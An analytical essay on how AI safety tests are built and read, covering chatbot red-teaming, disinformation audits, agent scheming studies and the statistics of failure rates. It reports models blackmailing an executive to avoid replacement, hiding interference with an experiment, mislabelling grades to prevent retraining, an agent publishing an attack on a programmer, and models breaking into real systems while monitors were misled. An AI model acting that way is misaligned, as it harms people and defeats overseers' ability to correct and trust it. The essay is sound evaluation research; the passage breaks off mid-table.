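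Many red-teamers disguise what they want, but CCDH's researchers gave signs of violent intent that should have made it easier for a chatbot to refuse. This weakens the argument that the testers caused the output. The large differences between chatbots weaken it further. If the scenarios alone had produced the results, the chatbots would have responded similarly, yet Perplexity helped every time while Claude usually refused. Claude also discouraged violence 76% of the time, which pulls up the average. If CCDH scored the same number of responses from each chatbot, the other nine discouraged violence only about 5% of the time.

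A fairer ranking would also need harmless versions of the same requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly on not assisting.

The situation can arise in real use. Kaun (2026) writes in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after a long conversation with ChatGPT about the attack. *Killer Apps*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), cites the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, after staff flagged it for possible violence, but had not told the police. Neither case shows that real attackers' conversations resemble CCDH's scripts.

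The 75% is an estimate of how often these chatbots help once a user has shown signs of planning an attack. It doesn't measure how common such conversations are, though they must be a tiny share of all chatbot use. For crimes this serious, how often the chatbots help is the more useful figure, for the reasons that apply to attackers in general. But it does not mean that three-quarters of teenagers' conversations with chatbots are dangerous, or even three-quarters of conversations with angry teenagers. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* is right to call the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

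The companies mostly answered that their products had changed. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, Google and OpenAI said they had brought in new models, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, as MobileSyrup reports. This may all be true, but a new model isn't automatically safer. In another CCDH test, with prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 53% of the time and the older GPT-4 43%. To show they had solved the problem, the companies could let CCDH repeat its 18 scenarios and add some they hadn't seen. The new scenarios matter because a company can block the published examples without making the chatbot any better at recognising danger.

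Meta had been running similar tests itself. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED magazine investigation, which found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had opened fake under-18 accounts. They sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without telling the companies behind them, and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined 3,748 prompts from one spreadsheet and found hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders and at least 239 about sex or romance. The work was still going on in April 2026.

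Meta defended this as safety benchmarking, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*. That is a good defence, and it applies equally to the Journal and CCDH. Meta could still consistently argue that tests with fake teenagers are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing products but can't measure how often real teenagers come to harm. But it would have trouble dismissing the test conversations as too hypothetical to matter, since it finished the 45,000-prompt round about four months after saying that about the Journal's tests.

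### Kremlin claims in chatbots' answers

Academics made the main objections in the dispute over Russian disinformation, whereas the audited companies made them in the other two. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Pravda is a group of about 150 websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that large language models will absorb them in training or find them when they search.

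Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. From both Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each, and collected 416 responses. Only 21 of these (5%) supported a false claim.

The two tests differed in almost every way. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard started from 15 false stories that the network had spread. Al Jazeera's opinion piece *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that two-thirds of the prompts either tried to provoke a falsehood or presented it as fact. It adds that NewsGuard counted an answer as disinformation even if the chatbot cautioned that the claim was unverified.

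| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Prompts | Based on 15 false stories, with two-thirds provoking or assuming the falsehood, according to critics | 13 yes-or-no questions: five from NewsGuard's report, three about widely debunked claims and five about obscure ones |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, and, according to critics, some cautious answers | Confirming the claim |
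| Failure rate | 33% | 5% |
| Question answered | Can users get chatbots to repeat these stories, including by pushing or misleading them? | How often do chatbots confirm a false claim when someone simply asks whether it is true? |

The wording of the prompts could explain much of the gap. Suppose there were twice as many provocative prompts as neutral ones, and the chatbots failed on 45% of the provocative prompts and 9% of the neutral ones. The overall failure rate would be 33%. NewsGuard's headline figure would be correct, and so would a critic who said that chatbots usually handle straightforward questions well. Separate rates for the two kinds of prompt would be more informative than the average.

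Differences in scoring could also explain a good deal. An answer such as "some outlets report this, but nobody has confirmed it" would fail under the strict rule that critics attribute to NewsGuard and pass under the one Alyukov and colleagues used. Neither rule is obviously right. If the story is a baseless claim that a named official stole money, that answer is misleading, but it is far from endorsing the claim. Scoring the same answers under both rules would show how much the choice of rule matters. However, Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and without those nobody else can repeat the original test exactly.

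The chatbots may also have changed. Alyukov and colleagues collected the chatbots' answers on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) publicised NewsGuard's findings, so the companies had time to respond. In November, University of Technology Sydney (2025) published an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false and linked to fact-checkers. Somebody may have fixed the problem by then, or these two chatbots might have handled the same questions well all along.

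The 5% average is rather uncertain. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 bad answers, and without it the rate would have been about 2%. Most of the 416 responses are repeats, which added little information because ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok gave a different verdict on the same question only 3–4% of the time. A different set of 13 questions could have produced a noticeably higher or lower rate.

Alyukov and colleagues also counted links to Pravda websites, which appeared in 34 responses, or 8%. Only four of those responses used the links to support a false claim. About a third of the rest presented Pravda as one side among conflicting reports, and just one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The links appeared in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure claims.

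Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main problem is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly unreliable ones. The pattern of links fits this explanation well, but it is weaker evidence against grooming through training data, because a chatbot could repeat a falsehood learned in training without linking to a source. Gemini, which confirmed the most false claims, never cited Pravda.

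They also argue that users are unlikely to see this material in normal conditions, since someone must ask a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. This is plausible, but neither their 5% nor NewsGuard's 33% measures how often users see it. Their questions all concerned Kremlin claims, and few people ask a chatbot whether a missile killed NATO generals in a particular Ukrainian city. Alyukov and colleagues accept that real-world evidence is scarce and suggest that AI companies release aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

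Even if such questions are rare overall, they may be common among people who have just read a rumour and want to check it. These people will often ask before journalists have investigated, when the only pages on the subject are the ones spreading the rumour. A propagandist could create this situation by inventing a story and encouraging readers to ask a chatbot about it. The obscure questions in both tests may therefore be fairly realistic for people checking a rumour.

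## Contrived scenarios in tests of AI agents

AI developers stage artificial tests of their own, some much stranger than posing as a teenager, although companies often dismiss outsiders' tests as artificial. Many of the developers' tests involve agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. The most disputed example is a 2025 study in which Anthropic tested its own models and, as an outsider, those of its competitors.

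### The blackmail study

Anthropic gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Anthropic used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) to tell Alex to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was dropping that aim, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared the company's new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair.

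In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail Kyle 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and GPT-4o 15%. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail him at first, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. None of the prompts included an instruction to blackmail him.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that nobody who could overrule him was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Steering misbehaviour towards a single act made it easier to count and compare across models. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, and thought it unlikely that these exact scenarios would ever occur.

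For comparison, the researchers also ran versions with only the threat of replacement, only the conflict over aims, or neither. Either one alone led some models to behave harmfully, while no model did so when both were absent. This is good evidence that these conditions caused the behaviour and that the models weren't sending threats at random.

Anthropic measured *p* fairly precisely for one situation in the sum of *w* × *p*, but that situation's share of real use, *w*, is practically zero. Although the 96% is a useful fact about that script, an employer can't use it to estimate how often an email agent will blackmail someone.

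### An existence proof without a threat model

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the complaints about realism. He wrote that the scenarios involved an unnatural combination of events and that the aim was "just to show an existence proof", which is the same argument Mook made about Harlow's monkeys. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it wants that training to hold even in far-fetched scenarios. The models had also misbehaved without a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards. Hubinger therefore considered the result a clear failure of safety training, of a kind researchers had seldom documented.

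Critics replied that the models had probably treated the emails as fiction and continued the plot. Hubinger thought this was very likely a large part of the explanation but didn't excuse the behavior, because Anthropic doesn't want a model that blackmails people whenever its surroundings resemble a story. Others argued that blackmail was defensible in the scenario because Alex was protecting the purpose it had been given. Hubinger pointed to the versions with no conflict over goals, where blackmail could protect only the model itself.

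Hubinger also described the study as one step in a binary search, a method of finding a point by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. At one end of the range are fictional scenarios that bring out misbehaviour, and at the other are realistic ones that don't. Researchers would narrow the range until they found the most realistic scenario in which models still misbehave. That would show how close the problem comes to ordinary use, but not how often it occurs there.

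The commentator nostalgebraist disagreed with Hubinger about what was missing, and thought the main fault was the lack of a threat model, an account of how the tested behaviour would lead to harm in reality, such as the four-step argument from a demonstration to a risk. Nostalgebraist found the scenario so bizarre that it was unclear what real situation it stood for, or whether the models' behaviour would even be wrong there.

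To show what a better test might look like, nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to resemble a real situation, in which a company was switching one of its product features from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3, as companies often do. nostalgebraist made the staff more professional and the switch less rushed, because Claude had kept raising the timetable as a reasonable concern. The rewrite also changed a surname, because Claude often guessed that Kyle's mistress was related to the chief executive and became more suspicious. The new scenario had three versions, one without the affair, and Claude Opus 4 went through each version ten times.

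Claude attempted blackmail in only one of the 30 runs, though ten of them had no affair to use. In only about half of the runs did it accept the switch without trying to subvert it. In others, it told colleagues about the affair or invented technical reasons why the change would be unsafe, and in its written reasoning it often described the switch as something like its own death. This alarmed nostalgebraist more than Anthropic's result had, because a company could easily send Claude similar emails.

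The rewritten scenarios had kept an instruction from Anthropic's system prompt for the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When nostalgebraist deleted this instruction from one version, Claude showed no self-protective reasoning in ten new runs and mostly tried to help the switch succeed. The same deletion did not stop the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario.

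Ten runs is a small number, and nostalgebraist called the work quick and dirty, but the experiment made a vague argument about realism measurable. A business might write an instruction like the one in the experiment without meaning any harm. The next step would be to find out how many real system prompts contain similar wording, and how many of the agents given those prompts are likely to read about their own replacement. Anthropic could search its customers' prompts for this, but an outsider would need its help.

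### Lessons from research on apes

The broadest criticism of such studies came from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and by 1978 many researchers expected a breakthrough. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

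Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal.
- Studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions.
- The theory behind them is weak or unclear.
- Researchers interpret their findings in exaggerated or unwarranted ways.

Their main example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, and deceived the worker by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for GPT-4. This criticism applies less to the blackmail study, because Anthropic reported rates over 100 runs and published its code.

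In discussing controls, Summerfield and colleagues cite a study of models that cheated at chess. The researchers reported that o3 "hacked" 74% of its games and DeepSeek R1 8%, but their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board.

One violation is enough to refute a developer's claim, so controls matter less when that is the only aim. A researcher needs controls to explain why the violation happened or to call it a tendency. Anthropic wanted to do both, so it was right to include a version of the scenario with no threat and no conflict.

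To illustrate the theoretical weakness, Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then receives information that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing maths problems and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing in a more frightening scenario. To rule that out, a researcher could run a harmless version of the same conflict and see whether the model wavers as often.

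Part of the objection about interpretation is to the words used to describe models' behaviour. Anthropic's report described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", which goes further than Hubinger's existence proof. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They are right that how a model behaves while playing a role is a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise. But an agent with a real email account can do harm while playing a role, because a real person receives the threat.

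The two sides hardly disagree about prevalence. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers can learn little from the blackmail scenario about how often models would do such things in the real world, and Hubinger never claimed otherwise. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers accompany every striking example with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the conditions.

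### Changing one condition at a time

By 2026, researchers were following more of this advice. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 400 scenarios in which an agent had a harmless task and access to files and online tools. They then varied whether the agent had a long-term goal, whether it was under pressure (for example, from a threat of replacement), whether it received hints about how to pursue the goal, and whether anyone was monitoring it. A language model classified each run by whether the agent had schemed.

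With no goal, pressure, hints or monitoring, the rate of scheming ranged from 22% to 32% across models. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points, while a long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. Detailed hints raised the rate for OpenAI's o1 to 98%. When three of the models learned that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning, their rates rose by about five percentage points.

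These differences are more useful than the rates themselves. They suggest that a company worried about its agents should look first at the goals it gives them. But some of the goals in the scenarios came close to instructions to misbehave. One agent's long-term goal was to gain lasting access to a bank's systems and make itself hard to remove. Summerfield and colleagues would point out that if the agent did so quietly, it was partly doing as it was told.

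Even the 22–32% is not a base rate for agents' work in general, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in a trial run that included a goal and a light hint. The models they tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also older, so the figures may not apply to the agents people use now.

The automatic judge is another reason for caution. Compared with human readers, it had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. This combination is possible only if the judge labelled every run in the comparison as scheming. The comparison therefore shows that about one in six of those labels was wrong, but not how well the judge identifies runs without scheming.

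### Agentic misalignment in 2026

The original blackmail scenario is now mostly of historical interest, because Anthropic has reported substantial progress in stopping its models from misbehaving in it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 newer models. In simulations, they found agents that secretly altered an experiment they had objected to, helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment, mislabelled other models' behaviour, and coached a person to disclose confidential information.

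The researchers began each search with an idea for a situation in which a failure would do harm. An automated auditor (itself a language model) then played out the situation with the model under test, and the researchers read the transcripts. When they found a convincing failure, they ran the scenario on a range of models, 20 times each.

In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. The other 11 models hid interference in one of their 220 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. Results varied even more in the payment scenario, where DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

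Lynch and colleagues attach 95% confidence intervals to these rates, and with only 20 runs the intervals are wide. By their method, 11 runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. The intervals account only for random variation between runs of the same scenario, not for mistakes by the model that scored the runs or for the difference between the scenario and real work.

The report also warns that the researchers were looking for failures and often tailored details to the models they were working with at the time. A model's low rate may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would bring out the same failure in it. Tailoring doesn't guarantee a high rate, though. The researchers developed the scenario about the experiment mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 never hid its interference.

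Their study of mislabelling is the best answer to the earlier critics, because it varied only one sentence of the prompt. Developers often have one model grade another's behaviour, then use the grades in training. The study showed various models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one condition, the prompt added that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models.

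The stated consequence changed Claude Mythos Preview's answers. The model answered wrongly 86% of the time with that sentence, 17% when the sentence attached the same consequence to a "yes" instead, and 28% with no such sentence. Models from other companies answered wrongly only 1% to 14% of the time with the original sentence, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to defend.

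This experiment also has the threat model that nostalgebraist asked for. Developers already use models as graders, they sometimes tell the grader what the grades are for, and a wrong grade can end up in the training data. But developers would still need to check a sample of real grades by hand to estimate how many are wrong.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a problem for all of these studies, because a model can recognise a test from clues such as an implausible company, a suspiciously convenient email or a person who writes like a chatbot.

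In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If models generally behave better when they think they are being tested, tests will understate the danger.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a simulated cybersecurity exercise that could tempt a model to attack outsiders. Every model that took a severely harmful action had first written that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors. If models do more harm when they think nobody can get hurt, tests will overstate the danger.

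The two results may not conflict. A model that recognises a test in a fictional office scenario can infer that the testers are watching for bad behaviour. In a hacking exercise, attacking is the assigned task, so a model that recognises a simulation has less reason to hold back.

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 40% of the tasks it thinks are fake and 5% of those it thinks are real. If it thinks 90% of test tasks are fake, its rate of harmful behavior in the test will be 36.5%. If it thinks only 2% of real tasks are fake, its rate in real use will be 5.7%. If the 40% and 5% were reversed, the rates would be 8.5% in the test and 39.3% in real use.

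Auditors can partly check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior by comparing the runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs of the scenario about the experiment. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show that the suspicion made any difference.

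A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Ruan and colleagues saw no sign of evaluation awareness in their models' reasoning, but they accept that this doesn't rule it out. Summerfield and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, inferring awareness from weak evidence. One well-known study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, and concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. But sorting other conversations correctly doesn't prove that a model applies the same judgement to its own.

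### Tests that make a system look safe

An ordinary technical setting can make a test miss a problem, just as evaluation awareness can. Lynch and colleagues first limited Claude Opus 4.8 to about 10,000 tokens (chunks of text roughly the size of a short word) for each grading task, and it gave the wrong answer 50% of the time. Many replies ran out of space before reaching an answer. With 32,000 tokens, the error rate rose to 74%, so an auditor who kept the smaller limit to save money would have reported a much lower rate.

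Small changes in wording can also change the result. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario, Llama 4 Maverick did not resort to blackmail under the first prompt, but it did after the prompt was reworded.

The most serious problem is a situation that nobody thinks to test. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave in a cybersecurity exercise. The company had never tested an exercise that could not be solved within its rules and also gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It added such tests only after the combination had arisen by accident.

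### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

Some agents have now misbehaved outside simulations. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in every contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. Willison (2026) wrote that the code was clearly AI-generated and the agent had responded to the rejection with a link to its post.

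What this case proves depends on who decided to write the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations: a person told the agent to retaliate, or the agent did so unprompted. He later obtained a record of the agent's activity, showing that it published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. No person works that long without a break, so the agent was probably running by itself at the time. But it could have been running by itself and still following a person's order to retaliate.

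The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. He called the project a social experiment and denied requesting the post or reading it before publication. His messages to the agent were usually brief, such as "Respond how you want." Shambaugh believes him, but the operator has an obvious reason to deny responsibility and left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

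He also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file was written in plain English and contained no jailbreak. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

The blackmail scenario in the 2025 study required an agent with a strong purpose, a person standing in its way and an opportunity to put pressure on that person. In this case, all three were present without a researcher arranging them. One passage of the system prompt had made a large difference in nostalgebraist's experiment. It was unclear whether ordinary users would write anything similar, but in this case at least one did.

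The case shows that an agent running on publicly available software can research, write and publish a personal attack. The evidence that it can do so without anyone asking is mostly the operator's own account. Nobody can repeat the event exactly, because the operator rotated between models from several companies.

The Shambaugh case also doesn't show how often agents attack people who reject their code. We don't know how many agents had their code rejected that month and moved on, or how many other people were attacked but didn't realise the writer was an AI or had no blog on which to complain. Shambaugh recognised the agent at once and had the time and skill to investigate it, which is partly why we know about the case. To estimate a rate, researchers could collect a few thousand rejected contributions from known agents and check what each agent did next.

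### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The second example began as routine tests in which Anthropic's models had to hack into a target machine and retrieve a secret. In four incidents, covering seven runs and four models, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left Claude connected. Claude gained access to real systems belonging to other organisations.

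In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from that point.

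In July 2026, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence without the preceding story, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

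Such incidents strengthen an existence claim in ways that a simulation can't. They show that the situation can arise and that the actions have consequences, since they affected real organisations. The researchers also didn't keep adjusting the scenario until a model misbehaved. But Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The models were also running without the safeguards that the public versions have, and Anthropic found that its newer safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it tested.

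Anthropic then built a simulation of similar conditions and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is probably real, since the newer models also did better in most of the other tests. The percentages are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour.

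Incidents in Anthropic's own records are hard to count accurately. One of the company's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An estimate of how often agents misbehave could therefore be far too low if it relies on a monitor that the agents' reasoning can mislead.

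Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents covering six runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The four incidents covered seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The transcripts came mostly from tests and training, so neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use. A more useful denominator would be the number of times an agent in real use faces an impossible task and unclear limits on what it may do, but Anthropic doesn't know how often that happens.

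## Calculating what a test result says about the real rate

In the payment scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the company's records alone in all 20 runs. A model that altered the records one time in ten would have a 12% chance of doing the same, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. So 20 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 10%, even for that one scenario. An auditor would need more information to turn the test result into a rate in real use.

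### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a system fails each attempt independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, a tester rules out any *p* that would have produced *n* passes less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than about 30 attempts, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

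| Attempts, all clean | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The rule is best known from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in medical journals to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

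AdvBench is a public collection of 520 harmful prompts. If a chatbot passes all of them, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could be anywhere from zero to 0.57%, at 95% confidence. Kaur also calculates that a chatbot that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that fails on one in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

Drug regulators apply the rule to subgroups such as age groups, and auditors should do the same with topics. If only 20 of the 520 prompts are about eating disorders, the upper limit on the rate for that topic is 14%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how hard the researchers looked. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, 520 clean results rule out only rates above about 1.1%.

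### Weighing one failure against none

A single failure in 520 prompts would prove that the chatbot can fail, and it would also give some information about the failure rate. Kaur measures this information with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. In the table below, the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one.

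| Failure rates compared | Result of 520 prompts | Chance if unsafe | Chance if acceptable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | No failures | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | One failure | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | No failures | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | One failure | 2.8% | 19.3% | 0.15 |

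For the rarer failure, neither result is strong evidence. An auditor who initially thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe would put the chance that it is unsafe at 44% after a clean result and 61% after one failure.

For the more common type of failure, either zero failures or one failure in 520 prompts is strong evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would fail about five times on average.

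Somewhere between these cases, a clean result and a single failure must be equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Kaur shows that this happens when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], where *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. With *n* = 520 prompts and *r* = 1/2, that rate is 1.33 in 1,000, and a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 1.4, while one failure multiplies them by the same amount. One failure is more informative than a clean result when the unsafe rate is lower than this, and less informative when it is higher.

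How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it needs a likelihood ratio of 1 in 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. For catastrophic failures that might be rarer still, Kaur concludes that developers should stop building ever larger sets of prompts and find another kind of evidence.

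### Attacks that work on everything

The same ratio shows why a high attack success rate can be worthless as evidence. Suppose a red team's campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of both kinds, the ratio is 1 whether it fails (0.1 ÷ 0.1) or succeeds (0.9 ÷ 0.9), so neither result changes the odds. A success would still be an existence proof that the model can be broken, but the campaign would break acceptable models just as often as unsafe ones.

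A campaign's result is also weak evidence if the campaign breaks unsafe and acceptable models at similar rates. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones.

An auditor can estimate the first rate by attacking a model known to have the weakness. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. Testing several products at least shows whether an attack's results differ between them, as they did for CCDH's violent scenarios.

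The calculation also depends on counting trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again from the beginning. By this count, GAO has one trial for each chatbot, however many messages its investigators sent.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All these sums assume that attempts are independent, but test prompts often come in families. Ten rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

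design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts in a family, and *ρ* (rho) measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. The limit from a clean result then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modeling the clustering statistically for published figures.

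Repeating a question has the same effect. If each chatbot in Alyukov and colleagues' test of Kremlin claims had always given the same answer to a repeated question, the 416 responses would have provided only as much information as 52.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how counting prompts instead of responses can confuse a reader. Four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, so the real share of such prompts is between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But the model answered each prompt five times. Users receive responses, so they would want to know how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and Kaur points out that the card did not give that number.

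### From the test's mix to the real mix

A clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use, however many independent prompts the tester uses, without an assumption linking the test to real use. A useful and fairly modest assumption is that each kind of user gets the same failure rate in both, even though the test contains the wrong proportions of each kind. The auditor can then correct the proportions with the earlier sum of *w* × *p*, multiplying each group's share of real use by its failure rate and adding the results.

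In the invented example below, a red team has measured the attackers' rate, and simulated users have supplied the other two.

| Group | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 conversations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 98.9% | 0.01% | 1 |
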